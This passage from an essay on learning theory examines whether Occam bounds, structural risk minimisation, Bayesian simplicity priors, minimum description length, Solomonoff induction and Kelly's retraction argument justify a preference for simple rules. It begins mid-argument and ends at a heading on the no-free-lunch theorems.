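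The statistician Cosma Shalizi argues in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) that the proof works because short rules are scarce. In his example, he numbers all rules in a list and considers only those whose serial number has the form *p*^(*p*^*p*), where *p* is a prime no larger than the number of examples. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, any of these rules that fits the examples has a risk of at most 0.8%. Yet nearly all of these rules are enormous, and the serial number for *p* = 7 already takes about 2.3 million bits to write.

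These rules are still simple by one measure, Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can compute the serial number for 7 and then run the corresponding rule. A cleaner example would be 168 classifiers made by tossing a coin for the label of every object. With forty attributes, each would almost certainly need about a trillion bits to describe in any ordinary language. The 0.8% limit would still hold for any that fitted 1,000 examples. But none of them would fit, since each has about one chance in 2^1000 of doing so. The bound applies only if something in the class fits, and it does not help us find such a class.

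### The anti-Occam algorithm and the reply to it

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann argues in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that if the theorem of Blumer and colleagues were a reason to favour simple hypotheses, a very similar theorem would be a reason to favour complex ones. An Occam algorithm in effect searches only the rules below a certain length, and the proof uses only the number of those rules. Herrmann's "anti-Occam" algorithm searches an equally large class of the most complex rules, so it needs the same number of examples. With 1,000 examples, the limit on risk is 7.2% for both the 2^100 simplest rules and the 2^100 most complex.

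According to Herrmann, a learner needs a small class and some guarantee that the class contains a rule close to the correct one. He calls the condition behind this guarantee a similarity property, and he thinks it is the main assumption, though it goes unstated.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that an anti-Occam algorithm isn't well defined, because any rule has endless longer paraphrases and there may be no most complex one to start from. A learner could count only the shortest version of each rule, but finding it is NP-hard for some classes. Shalizi thinks this objection is unfair to Herrmann. Anti-Occam algorithms seem to him well defined, though they depend on the representation, as Occam algorithms do. The difficulty disappears on a small set of objects. In the code that allowed either a decision tree or a list, no classifier on three attributes needed more than 9 bits, so those that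 needed 9 were the most complex. Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves say the problem isn't fatal to Herrmann's general argument.

Their other reply is that an Occam algorithm doesn't need a similarity property, because its restricted class always includes the correct rule. The correct rule has ℓ bits, and the algorithm considers every rule of up to ℓ^c *m*^α bits, which is at least ℓ. To be certain of including a correct rule of ℓ bits, an anti-Occam algorithm would have to consider everything longer as well, which is nearly every classifier. With forty attributes, by the formula, it would then need about 15 trillion examples to get the risk down to 5%, although there are only about a trillion possible objects.

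This reply works well if the correct rule is short. If the correct rule takes a trillion bits, an Occam algorithm also needs trillions of examples, whereas an anti-Occam algorithm might have the rule in its class from the start. Each method does well when the correct rule is one it considers early, and neither proof gives a reason to expect a short rule or a long one.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no epistemic justification of Occam's razor, meaning no reason to think simple rules more likely to be accurate. They defend the algorithms as a pragmatic basis for learning. A learner that knows nothing else about the correct rule can start with the shortest rules and raise the length limit until a rule fits the data. Length is convenient for this because it can't go below zero and because there are few short rules. They add that in principle any other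 discrete quantity with a natural minimum would work.

They also read the more philosophical passages in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose", which gives technical work a broader context and isn't meant to be relied on much. Sterkenburg quotes one such passage: "Occam's Razor produces hypotheses that with high probability will be predictive of future observations". Whatever the passage was for, Herrmann was responding to writers who took the claim literally.

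Herrmann also complained about the direction of the theorem. He thought it would be more impressive if every learnable class had an Occam algorithm. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt had proved something close to this in 1990 for classes that are closed under exception lists, meaning that changing any rule's answer on a short list of objects gives another rule in the class. However, the complexity of the rule their algorithm returned depended on δ. Keinath-Esmail (2023) removed this dependence in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*.

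The construction takes any successful learner, lets it return a rule that gets a few of the examples wrong, and appends a list of the exceptions. The combined rule is shorter than a full record of the data, so it counts as nearly simple. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that this shows only that an Occam algorithm exists for such classes, not that it does better than the original learner.

Practical considerations can also favour the larger class. Consider rules that join three templates with "or". Finding one that fits a set of examples is NP-hard. But every such rule can also be written as many conditions joined by "and", each mentioning at most three attributes, and a learner can find a fitting rule of this second form quickly. The second class is much larger, so it needs more data. By the formula, with forty attributes, about 2,700 examples are enough to guarantee a risk below 5% for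 the first class, compared with about 1.1 million for the second. A learner with plenty of data and little computing time should choose the larger class.

### Simple classes and empirical risk minimisation

Sterkenburg (2024) accepts that theorems of this kind can't justify a preference for simple classifiers, and instead defends a preference for simple classes. His argument concerns empirical risk minimisation (picking a classifier with the lowest training error) and allows for noise, so no classifier may fit perfectly.

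By the law of large numbers, the training error of a classifier chosen before seeing the data approaches its risk as the examples accumulate. That guarantee isn't enough when we choose a classifier because its training error is low. If a thousand people each guess ten coin tosses, there is a 62% chance that at least one gets all ten right, but that person is no better than anyone else at guessing the eleventh. A learner needs the stronger property of uniform convergence, which means that, given enough examples, the training errors of all classifiers in the class are probably simultaneously within ε of their risks.

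Suppose this holds. Write *ĥ* for the classifier with the lowest training error and *h\** for the one with the lowest risk. Then

R(*ĥ*) ≤ training error of *ĥ* + ε ≤ training error of *h\** + ε ≤ R(*h\**) + 2ε

The middle step holds because no classifier in the class has a lower training error than *ĥ*, and the other two follow from uniform convergence. Sterkenburg gets two guarantees from the chain. The first inequality means the training error is a fair indication of the risk, which he calls "what you see is what you get". The whole chain means the risk of the learner's choice is within 2ε of the risk of the best classifier in the class.

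Which classes have uniform convergence? Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has it, whatever the distribution, if and only if its VC dimension (the largest number of objects it can label in every possible way) is finite. If a class can label any number of objects in every way, some member will match even completely random labels, and a training error of zero is then no evidence of anything. When the VC dimension is finite, the error term is roughly

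ε = C √( (VC dimension + ln 1/δ) / *m* )

where C is a constant. With δ = 0.05, a class with a VC dimension of 100 needs about eight times as many examples as one with a VC dimension of 10 for the same error term.

Sterkenburg argues that one should aim to keep the class simple, meaning low in VC dimension, because the two guarantees require it and one should aim to have them. He calls this a means-ends argument because it recommends simplicity as a way to get the guarantees, without assuming that the correct rule is simple.

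The first premise is a theorem. The second can't hold without restriction, because the simplest possible class contains a single classifier and has a VC dimension of 0. Its guarantee is excellent, but there is nothing left to learn. The problem shows up when we split the risk of *ĥ* into two parts:

R(*ĥ*) = R(*h\**) + [ R(*ĥ*) − R(*h\**) ]

The first part, the approximation error, is the risk of the best classifier in the class. The second part, the estimation error, is the additional risk of the classifier the learner chooses. A low VC dimension limits the estimation error but not the approximation error.

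The template learner in the three-attribute example has this problem if the correct rule is h2. Every template gets at least two of the eight objects wrong, so if all eight are equally common, the learner's risk cannot fall below 25%. Five examples were too few to reveal the mistake, but with more data the best template's training error will climb towards 25%, which is a sign that the class was a bad choice.

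The computer scientist Pedro Domingos objected in 1999 that results of this kind do not help us choose a class. If we pick a small class in advance and a classifier in it fits the data, we can be confident in that classifier, but whether any of them fits is a matter of luck. Sterkenburg agrees, and replies that the choice has to come from prior knowledge. Everyone starts an inquiry with some beliefs, and it is still useful to ask how to proceed from them. He therefore recommends expressing prior knowledge in as simple a class as it allows.

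That recommendation seems right, but it differs from the simplicity proposal. It compares classes, and it applies before the data arrive. Once a learner has decided on a class containing h1, h2 and h3, it doesn't help the learner choose among them. A class of three extremely complicated classifiers also counts as simple, since three classifiers can't produce every possible labeling of two or more objects.

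### Structural risk minimisation

Sterkenburg's second paper starts from the worry that prior knowledge is often too weak to support a simple class. People who train deep neural networks, for instance, usually start with very large, generic classes. Simplicity returns later through regularisation, which accepts a somewhat higher training error in exchange for lower complexity. Sterkenburg (2026) tries to justify this practice through structural risk minimisation, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed in 1974.

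The learner first arranges a large class into a sequence of smaller ones, H1, H2 and so on, each with a finite VC dimension. Polynomials are the usual example, with straight lines first, then quadratics, then cubics. Each class Hn also gets a weight w(*n*), and the weights again sum to at most 1. The learner then chooses the classifier that minimises

training error + C √( (VC dimension of Hn + ln 1/w(*n*) + ln 1/δ) / *m* )

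where Hn is the class in the sequence that contains the classifier and has the smallest penalty.

Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100 and equal weights. Take δ = 0.05 and set C to 1 for simplicity. The best classifier in H10 has a training error of 6%, and the best in H50 has 3%. With 10,000 examples, the penalties are 4.2% and 7.6%, so the totals are 10.2% and 10.6%, and the learner chooses the classifier from H10. If the training errors stay the same with 40,000 examples, the penalties halve, the totals become 8.1% and 6.8%, and the learner chooses the classifier from H50. The method therefore favours the simpler class only until there is enough data to support a richer one.

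The guarantee resembles the earlier one. With high probability, the risk of the learner's choice exceeds the lowest risk of any classifier in the sequence by at most twice the penalty. But here the penalty is the one for the class containing the best classifier, and nobody knows in advance which class that is. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee an oracle bound.

Empirical risk minimisation can't provide this when the whole collection has an infinite VC dimension, as the class of all polynomials does. Sterkenburg proves it with a very noisy distribution. For any number of examples *m*, the distribution covers 2*m* equally common objects that the class can label in every way, and their labels agree with some reference rule only two-thirds of the time. Many objects will appear just once in the training data, some with the wrong label, and a learner that minimises training error will copy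 those wrong labels. For all large enough *m*, the probability that its risk exceeds the reference rule's by at least 1/48 is more than 1/45. More data don't help, because there is another such distribution for every larger *m*.

A learner could avoid this problem by aiming only for consistency, which requires that its risk eventually approach the lowest possible, however long that takes. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that when the possible objects form a countable list, even a learner that memorises the data and answers 0 for everything else is consistent. Sterkenburg therefore relies instead on the oracle bound and the assurance that what you see is what you get.

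There is some dispute over whether the penalty measures simplicity. Harman and Kulkarni prefer to say that the method trades fit against "something else". Sterkenburg answers that VC dimension is a reasonable measure of a class's complexity, and more robust than counting parameters. But the penalty for an individual classifier depends on which class it is put in. In the extreme case where each class in the sequence contains one classifier, the VC dimensions are all the same, so the penalties differ only because of the weights. This gives a version of the weighted Occam bound, in which a complicated rule can have the largest weight.

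### Whether the argument assumes what it sets out to prove

If the guarantee is better when the best classifier is in an early class, then structural risk minimisation seems to work only when the world matches the learner's idea of simplicity. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues compared it with empirical risk minimisation, and their guarantees favoured structural risk minimisation in a "simple world" and empirical risk minimisation in a "complex world". The philosopher John Norton argues more generally that talk of simplicity stands in for particular facts about the subject. On his view, fitting straight lines before quadratics is a good policy only where straight lines correspond to stronger or more probable processes.

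Sterkenburg's answer borrows the idea of luckiness from the literature on minimum description length. A learner who uses structural risk minimisation gains a lot if an early class contains the best classifier, and loses very little if no early class does. The sequence of 100 classes is an example. The figures below are its error terms with 10,000 examples, again with C set to 1 and δ to 0.05. They are useful only for comparison, because the true constant is different.

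| Class containing the best classifier | Empirical risk minimisation on H100 | Structural risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| H25 | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| H50 | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| H75 | 10.1% | 9.1% |
| H100 | 10.1% | 10.4% |

Structural risk minimisation has the smaller error term if the best classifier is in any of the first 95 classes. If it is only in one of the last five, the error term is at most about 2% larger in relative terms. The advantage is less impressive for short sequences. Sterkenburg's own first example has just two classes, straight lines and quadratic curves that divide a plane, and he admits that the gain there doesn't look significant. (He gives their VC dimensions as 4 and 5, although the standard values are 3 and 6. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

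The learner turned to the sequence because the guarantee for the full class was too weak to use, so a guarantee that is only slightly weaker is little help. Sterkenburg therefore adds that the result gives the learner some idea whether to go ahead or start again, without having assumed that the world is simple. If the method returns a classifier from an early class, the training error is a good indication of the risk. A low training error suggests that the learner was lucky, and a high one suggests that the sequence was a poor choice. If the method returns a classifier from a late class despite the heavy penalty, that is also a sign that the sequence was wrong. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Peter Grünwald's remark that a strategy can't be true or false, only "clever" or "stupid".

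I think this answers the charge of circularity, at least for regularising in general. The comparison in the table doesn't assume that the best classifier is in an early class, but it doesn't show that this is likely either. Although 95 of the 100 classes do better, the best classifier could still be much more likely to be in one of the last five.

The argument still depends on the choice of sequence. A sequence built from *a′* instead of *a* would give the same table, because the calculation uses only the VC dimensions and the weights. Sterkenburg accepts that the theory can't show which sequence is right. His argument therefore supports choosing some sequence in advance and regularising accordingly, but not always preferring a straight line to a quadratic when both fit equally well.

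The claim that one must trade fit for simplicity to get these guarantees also has a gap. Sterkenburg's proof rules out empirical risk minimisation, but some other method might do equally well without the trade. He mentions cross-validation, which compares classifiers by testing them on data held back from training, as a possible example. He makes no claim about less well understood techniques such as early stopping, which halts the training of a neural network before it fits the data fully. He leaves for later work the question of why very large networks can generalise well without regularisation.

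### One distribution and one loss function

The 95% in these guarantees is a probability over draws of the training data, so a person who always relies on such limits will be wrong in at most 5% of cases in the long run. Someone who has found a 100-bit rule that fits 1,000 examples can't conclude that there is a 95% probability that its risk is below 7.2%. The limits have to hold for the worst possible distribution, so they are often pessimistic. Sterkenburg cites experiments from 1992 in which far fewer examples were enough.

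The guarantee limits the risk under the 0-1 loss, and this gives only a loose limit on the risk under other loss functions. With the earlier mushroom losses (10 for calling a poisonous one safe, 1 for throwing away a safe one), a classifier with an error rate of at most 7.2% has an average loss of at most 0.72 per mushroom. If half the mushrooms are safe, throwing them all away has an average loss of 0.5. So the guarantee doesn't show that using the classifier is better than throwing every mushroom away.

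The guarantee also covers only the distribution that the examples came from. Suppose that h1 and h2, now defined on forty attributes, have codes of at most 25 bits each and both fit 1,000 examples. With δ = 0.05, each has a risk of at most about 2%, so they disagree on at most about 4% of objects from that distribution. If all objects were equally common, they would disagree on a quarter of them. Both rules probably fit because the objects on which they disagree are rare in this distribution. As long as those objects stay rare, the learner's choice between the rules makes little difference to the error rate.

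None of this makes the simpler rule more likely to be true. Shalizi objects that Occam's razor is about truth, whereas a model known to be wrong can predict better than the correct one, for instance when the correct model has too many parts to estimate from the available data. The philosopher Kevin Kelly similarly complains that these arguments concern passive prediction, although people act on their beliefs and their actions can change the distribution. Sterkenburg accepts both of Kelly's points as limits on the whole framework. The bounds don't give a probability that h1 is the correct rule, and neither do the weights w(*h*), since the proof works for any weights that sum to at most 1. A learner can read the weights as probabilities only by adopting them as a prior.

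## Prior probabilities that favour simplicity

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every classifier, called the prior, and uses the training data to turn it into a new set of probabilities, called the posterior. Bayes' theorem gives the rule. For two classifiers it reads

P(h1 | data) / P(h2 | data) = [ P(data | h1) / P(data | h2) ] × [ P(h1) / P(h2) ]

The first ratio on the right compares the likelihoods of h1 and h2, where a classifier's likelihood is the probability of the observed labels if that classifier is the correct rule. Without noise, both likelihoods are 1 because both rules fit all five examples. The posterior ratio therefore equals the prior ratio. A simplicity prior gives the simpler rule a higher prior probability, so its posterior probability is also higher.

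How strongly a simplicity prior favours the simpler classifier depends on the code. The usual prior gives a rule of L bits the weight 2^(−L), as the Occam bound does. In the code that allows either a decision tree or a list of labels, h1 takes 8 bits and each of the other seven classifiers that fit takes 9. That makes h1 twice as probable as h2, but its posterior probability is only 2/9 (about 22%). In the code that allows only trees, h1 takes 7 bits and h2 takes 17, so h1 is 1,024 times as probable. More examples will not change either ratio unless they include 011 or 110, the two objects on which h1 and h2 disagree.

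### The charge of circularity

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, thinks this explanation of Occam's razor is too easy, because anyone can give simple theories high prior probabilities and then use Bayes' theorem to favour them. The same procedure would justify a preference for complicated theories. In his words, it "could equally 'explain' any prior bias and, hence, explains none". He also compares simplicity to a broken thermometer. An indicator has to respond to what it indicates, but Occam's razor gives the answer "simple" however complex the truth is.

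Many Bayesians would accept this but deny that it is a problem. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, describes what he calls the establishment view, on which rationality requires coherent degrees of belief and updating by Bayes' theorem but does not dictate the prior. The prior expresses a person's inductive assumptions, which have no absolute justification. This view is consistent, but it doesn't help the simplicity proposal, because it implies that someone whose prior favours h2 has made no mistake.

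### A rich class spreads its probability more thinly

A more subtle argument seems to avoid the bias. The learner first divides the probability equally between a simple class of classifiers and a rich one, then divides each class's share equally among its classifiers, rather than giving each classifier a probability directly.

Take the six rules *a*, *b*, *c* and their negations as the simple class, and all 256 classifiers as the rich one. Each class starts at 1/2. Only one of the six simple rules fits the five examples, so the simple class gives the observed labels a probability of 1/6. In the rich class 8 of the 256 fit, which gives 8/256, or 1/32. (Statisticians call these averages marginal likelihoods.)

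| | Six single-attribute rules | All 256 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of the observed labels | 1/6 | 1/32 |
| Posterior | 84% | 16% |

The rich class does worse because it spread its probability over all 32 ways of labelling the five objects, whereas the simple class allowed only six of them. The learner started with equal prior probabilities for the two classes and now assigns a probability of 92% to h1's label on each unseen object.

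Kelly answers that the preference for simplicity was already present in the prior probabilities of the particular versions of each theory. Suppose a simple theory can be true in one way and a complex theory in *k* ways. Equal probabilities for the two theories make the simple one *k* times as probable as any particular version of the complex one. If the data rule out every version but one, the simple theory is still *k* times as probable as the version that remains. In the example, h1 starts with 1/12 from the simple class and 1/512 from the rich one, while h2 has only the 1/512. So h1 is about 44 times as probable as h2, both before the first example and after the fifth. If a learner instead gives each of the 256 classifiers a probability of 1/256, the eight that fit the examples are tied at 1/8.

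Kelly concludes that a prior that is fair under one partition of the possibilities is biased under another. This seems hard to avoid. The calculation is still useful to someone who thinks there is an even chance that a single attribute determines the label, since 84% is then the correct posterior, but it gives other people no reason to adopt that prior.

The philosopher Roger White made a related argument in 2005 about a sealed box with a dial and a pointer. An unknown mechanism inside determines how the pointer responds to the dial. Mechanisms with more kinds of parts can compute more functions, so the probability assigned to more complex mechanisms is divided among more functions. White thought that simpler functions should therefore be more probable, provided that the mechanism isn't considerably more likely to be complex than simple.

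Smith (2008) points out in *Oversimplification* that, on the most natural reading, the argument doesn't need even that assumption. A function that requires eight kinds of parts gets a share of the probability at levels 8 and above, while one that requires ten gets a share only at levels 10 and above. The simpler function is therefore more probable whatever the probabilities of the levels are. Likewise, h1 belongs to both classes, so it is about 1.4 times as probable as h2 even if the simple class starts with only 1% of the probability.

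Smith objects to the way the argument uses levels of complexity. Two gears with irregular edges can compute an extremely complicated function, so counting a mechanism's parts doesn't measure the complexity of the function it computes. Smith also asks why anyone should spread probability evenly over levels of complexity instead of over functions. White had compared the choice to guessing how many children the new neighbours have, where nobody would start by giving equal probability to every arrangement of children in the house. Smith replies that with a pair of dice, it is right to start by giving equal probability to the 36 arrangements, not to the 11 possible totals.

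(Smith says that spreading probability evenly over functions reverses White's principle. It makes it very likely that the function is some complex one, since there are more of those, but any two particular functions are then equally probable. The result is a tie, not a preference for complexity.)

Dice give us a physical reason to treat the arrangements as equally probable, but for classifiers the choice of partition is open, and the recoding shows how much the predictions depend on it. A learner who uses *a′*, *b′* and *c′* has a different set of six single-attribute rules. As before, only one rule fits, the labels have probabilities of 1/6 and 1/32, and the simple class ends with a probability of 84%. But the rule that fits is now *a′*, which is h2, so the probability that 011 has the label 1 is 92%, compared with 8% in the old language.

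A learner could also hedge by giving a third of the prior to each of the two small classes of six rules and a third to the full class. The posterior is then about 46% for each small class and 9% for the full class. This favours h1 and h2 over h3, which has no small class of its own, but leaves h1 and h2 tied.

Some philosophers hope that the world supplies the right partition. *Notes on Occam via Solomonoff vs. hierarchical Bayes* proposes to divide the probability equally among theories of what fundamentally exists, then among the specific hypotheses within each. This would automatically penalise a theory that posits more adjustable things, with no need to measure the length of its description. The essay acknowledges that it isn't clear what counts as a fundamental theory. Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's could be two fundamental theories, or two versions of one theory that planets move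 along circles. The proposal also wouldn't separate h1 from h2 in the car photographs example, where *a* and *a′* are both natural properties.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, usually shortened to MDL, reaches similar results without talking about beliefs. In its original form, the learner chooses the rule that minimises

bits needed to write the rule + bits needed to write the labels, given the rule

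If a rule of L bits has a prior probability of 2^(−L), and the code for the labels uses −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the labels under the rule, then the rule with the shortest total description (rule plus labels) has the highest posterior probability. This follows from taking logarithms in Bayes' theorem.

The second term matters when rules make mistakes. Suppose a 10-bit rule gets 20 of 1,000 examples wrong. Stating the number of exceptions takes about 10 bits and identifying them takes about 138, so the total, including the rule, is about 158 bits. A 200-bit rule with no mistakes takes about 210, so MDL selects the short rule. If the short rule is still wrong 2% of the time after 10,000 examples, its total rises to about 1,430 bits, while the long rule's is about 213. Like structural risk minimisation, MDL selects a more complicated rule once there are enough data to justify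 it.

Newer versions compare whole classes. Shiffrin, Chandramouli and Grünwald's *Bayes Factors, Relations to Minimum Description Length, and Overlapping Model Classes* explains one of them, normalised maximum likelihood, alongside the Bayesian calculation. The Bayesian method takes a weighted sum of the probabilities that all the members of a class give to the observed data. Normalised maximum likelihood takes only the highest of those probabilities and divides it by the sum of the highest probabilities that the class gives to each possible data set. This sum is large for a class that could have fitted any data set well, which lowers that class's score.

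On the five examples, the six simple rules can produce 6 of the 32 possible labellings. Each of these labellings has a probability of 1 under the rule that produces it, so the simple class scores 1/6. The full class can produce all 32 and scores 1/32. These scores equal the Bayesian figures and correspond to code lengths of 2.6 bits and 5 bits.

The two methods can disagree when classes overlap, as they do here, because the six simple rules are also among the 256. Shiffrin and colleagues recommend deleting the shared members from the larger class. That leaves 250 classifiers, of which 7 fit. With h1 no longer counted in favour of both classes, the Bayesian posterior for the simple class rises from 84% to 86%.

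MDL depends on language in the same way the prior does. After the recoding, the class containing h2 gets the 2.6-bit code. Kelly notes that people who use MDL in machine learning know they have to fit the coding scheme to the problem. That's sensible, but it means the scheme contains knowledge about the problem that didn't come from simplicity.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior over sequences of bits that was supposed to work for every problem. Putting the objects in a fixed order and writing down their labels turns a classifier into such a sequence, so predicting the next bit means predicting the next label.

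The definition uses a universal machine U that reads its input one bit at a time and can add to its output but never take anything back. Feed the machine random bits, as if by tossing a fair coin. The prior probability of a sequence σ is the probability that the machine's output begins with σ:

Q(σ) = Σ 2^(−length of *p*)

The sum runs over the inputs *p* that make U print σ or a continuation of it, except those that extend a shorter such input. Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, explains how this favours compressible sequences. Short inputs are more likely to come up by chance, so a sequence with a short description has a high probability. To predict the next bit, the learner compares Q(σ0) with Q(σ1). If the only important description of σ1 is 10 bits long and the only important one of σ0 is 13, the odds are 8 to 1 that the next bit is a 1.

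The most important property of Q is dominance. (The word here refers to probabilities and has nothing to do with utility functions.) Let μ be any probability distribution over sequences that a program can compute, and let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for μ on U. Then for every sequence σ

Q(σ) ≥ 2^(−K) μ(σ)

This is because random input has probability 2^(−K) of starting with the program for μ, after which the machine's output follows μ. So whatever the true distribution is, Q underestimates the probability of the data by at most a fixed factor, however long the sequence is.

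This limits prediction errors. Consider first a sequence without randomness, such as the binary digits of π, and measure the loss on each bit as −log₂ of the probability the learner gave to the bit that occurred. By dominance, the losses add up to at most K bits over the whole infinite sequence. The loss is at least one bit every time the learner gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so with K = 100 this can happen at most 100 times.

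For random sequences the comparison is between the learner's probability for the next bit and the true one. The total expected excess loss is again at most K bits, or K ln 2 in natural units. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) says that twice the squared difference between the two probabilities is at most the expected excess loss. Adding up over all predictions gives

total expected squared error ≤ (K ln 2) / 2

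which for K = 100 is about 35. The predictions can therefore be off by more than 0.1 on at most about 3,500 occasions on average, out of infinitely many.

These results are strong for long sequences. With forty attributes there are about a trillion possible objects, and if a 100-bit program can print their labels in numerical order, the learner will make at most 100 such mistakes. For the three-attribute example the limit is useless, since there are only eight labels to get wrong. The theorem also doesn't determine when the mistakes will happen. A learner that sees the correct label after every prediction has an easier task than one that must label everything after five examples.

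### What computability assumes

The guarantee requires that the data come from a distribution that some program can compute. This covers fair and biased coins and any process that a computer can simulate, which is why some of Solomonoff's admirers have called the theory a solution to the problem of induction. But the requirement is still an assumption about the world, and Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature isn't, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". On a finite set of objects the assumption is always true, since a program can contain the list of labels. It therefore excludes none of the 256 classifiers and can't favour h1 over the others.

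Another option is to treat computability as a limit on predictors instead of on nature. Q's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant on every sequence. If people can use only computable methods, Q would be about as good in the long run as any method available to them.

But Q isn't computable. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the basic argument in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence, because it can run the predictor, yet the predictor never learns to predict it. So no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. A program can approximate Solomonoff's predictions by repeatedly revising its estimates, but its users never know how close the current estimate is. Anyone who has to make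 a prediction needs a rule for when to stop the program, and if that rule is computable, Putnam's argument applies to the program and the rule together.

Q also depends on the choice of universal machine, as Kolmogorov complexity does. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller looked for a way to average over all machines, which requires a probability distribution over them. According to Sterkenburg, Müller concluded that no approach of this kind completely removes the dependence.

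Defenders usually answer that versions of Q based on different machines converge as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that these replies are incompatible, because the computable approximations do not always converge. Someone who relies on an approximation therefore can't appeal to convergence to dismiss concerns about the choice of machine.

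### The same predictors without short programs

Solomonoff's predictor prefers sequences with short descriptions, and a theorem shows that it is reliable whenever the data come from a computable source. This seems to support the simplicity proposal, but it does not by itself establish that the predictor is reliable because it prefers short descriptions.

Sterkenburg's objection starts from the fair coin in the definition. Short inputs are more probable only because each bit has a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed on 1 nine times in ten, an input of ten 1s would have a probability of 35% and the one-bit input 0 a probability of 10%, so the longer input would count for more. In *Occam's data-compressor*, Sterkenburg (2015) states that the universal machines give exactly the same set of predictors when the fair coin is replaced by any computable distribution that is nonatomic, meaning that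 no single infinite sequence has a positive probability. The result requires a technical condition on how the machines encode one another.

For every predictor that one machine produces from a fair coin, another machine produces the same predictor from a biased coin. With the biased coin, the weights of the inputs are not determined by their lengths. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) calls the fair coin "only circumstantial" and treats the link with short descriptions as an artefact of one way of writing the definition.

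A companion theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter shows that the predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures over all effective sources, with effective weights. "Effective" here means that a program can approximate the probabilities from below, a slightly weaker requirement than computability. Choosing a universal machine is therefore the same as choosing a prior over these sources. Sterkenburg uses this result to restate the premises of the argument for Occam's razor. The first becomes that certain predictors are based on the assumption that the source is effective, and the second that these predictors are reliable if it is. Restated this way, the argument doesn't reveal anything about simplicity.

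He adds that this reliability isn't unique to effective sources. The guarantee comes from dominance, which requires only positive weights, so any Bayesian who gives positive weight to each member of a countable class gets a limit of −log₂ of the true member's weight. If a very complicated source has a weight of 2^(−100), the limit on the expected squared error is about 35, the same as for a simple source with that weight.

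This seems decisive against the attempt to derive Occam's razor from the theorem. Solomonoff's predictor still prefers short programs when the machine is fixed as U and the coin is fair. But the set also contains a predictor that gives the labels of h3 the largest weight, and the general guarantee covers that predictor too.

Every choice of prior leaves a weak bias towards shorter programs. The weights of infinitely many programs must add up to no more than 1, so beyond some length all the remaining programs together have a probability below one in a million. A prior therefore can't give every program the same weight, but it can still give the largest weight to one particular program of 10,000 bits. This weak bias also doesn't determine how h1 and h2 rank.

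### The fewest changes of mind

Kelly thinks a defence of simplicity has to give up the idea that simple theories are more likely to be true. He proposes that preferring them leads to the truth with the fewest retractions (taking back a theory one has accepted).

His main example is a device that emits a finite number of particles at irregular intervals. Nobody knows how many it will emit or when the last one will come, and the task is to settle eventually on the right number. A scientist who follows Occam's razor never counts a particle before it appears. The scientist says "two" after two particles and changes to "three" if a third arrives, which means at most one retraction per particle.

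Now suppose a bolder scientist says "three" after seeing only two particles. If no third particle appears for long enough, this scientist has to go back to "two", or else would never reach the right answer if it were two. If a third particle then appears, the scientist has to retract "two" as well. The bold scientist has now made two retractions and the cautious one has made one, and any later particles can force both to retract again.

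Kelly argues that nature can force any method that is sure to reach the truth to make at least as many retractions as the Occam method. He also argues that if a method departs from Occam's razor, nature can force it to make more retractions than the Occam method, counting from the departure. A scientist who was asleep when a particle appeared may have avoided an earlier retraction by luck, but Kelly doesn't let that luck offset later unnecessary retractions. He sketches the proofs for a broad range of problems, including curve fitting and causal graphs, but leaves much of the mathematics to other work.

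The argument uses no prior, so it avoids Kelly's charge of circularity against Bayesians. It also defines simplicity differently. A world with five particles can look like a world with two for any length of time, but a two-particle world can never look like one with five. One theory is simpler than another if a world where the second is true can look like a world where the first is true in this way. Ranking theories by description length can give a different order. *Kevin T. Kelly's Ockham Efficiency Theorem*, an online explanation of the result, gives a small arithmetic language in which 12 has a shorter expression than 11. A scientist who had seen eleven particles and preferred short descriptions would have to predict a twelfth.

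Since this kind of simplicity depends on what observations could show, it doesn't change when someone renames the colours or the attributes. Kelly calls it "grue-proof". But it often doesn't identify a simplest hypothesis. If a learner will eventually see all eight objects, neither h1 nor h2 is simpler than the other, because observing 011 or 110 would tell them apart. Under Kelly's version of Occam's razor, a learner may choose an answer only if it is uniquely simplest and should otherwise suspend judgement, which for h1, h2 and h3 means waiting for more labels. Kelly says his defence does not extend to inferring arbitrary computable functions.

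Which answer is simplest also depends on the question. If the objects never run out and the question is whether a particular law holds without exception, that law is the simplest answer until something refutes it. Someone who asked about a rival law would start with the rival as the simplest answer. Kelly considers this an advantage because statisticians test a null hypothesis the same way, but it can't help anyone who has to choose between the two laws.

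The theorem also provides no guarantee about the next prediction. It concerns the worst case, in which particles appear in whatever pattern causes the most retractions, and it counts retractions before reaching the right theory rather than wrong labels. Readers of the online explanation raised the case of a device that has emitted a particle every ten seconds for a million seconds. Most people would expect another in ten seconds, but Kelly's razor provides no basis for that expectation.

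Kelly's own statistical example shows how long a preference for simplicity can give the wrong answer. The task is to decide which of two averages differ from zero, when their true values are 0.05 and 0.005. Kelly uses the Bayesian information criterion, a scoring rule that penalises extra parameters. At around 200 observations, it starts to favour the theory that both averages are zero. At around 30,000, it switches to the theory that one of them is zero. It doesn't reach the correct answer, that neither is zero, until there are millions of observations. It makes the fewest retractions in reaching that answer, but the theories it selects before then are too simple.

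## What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

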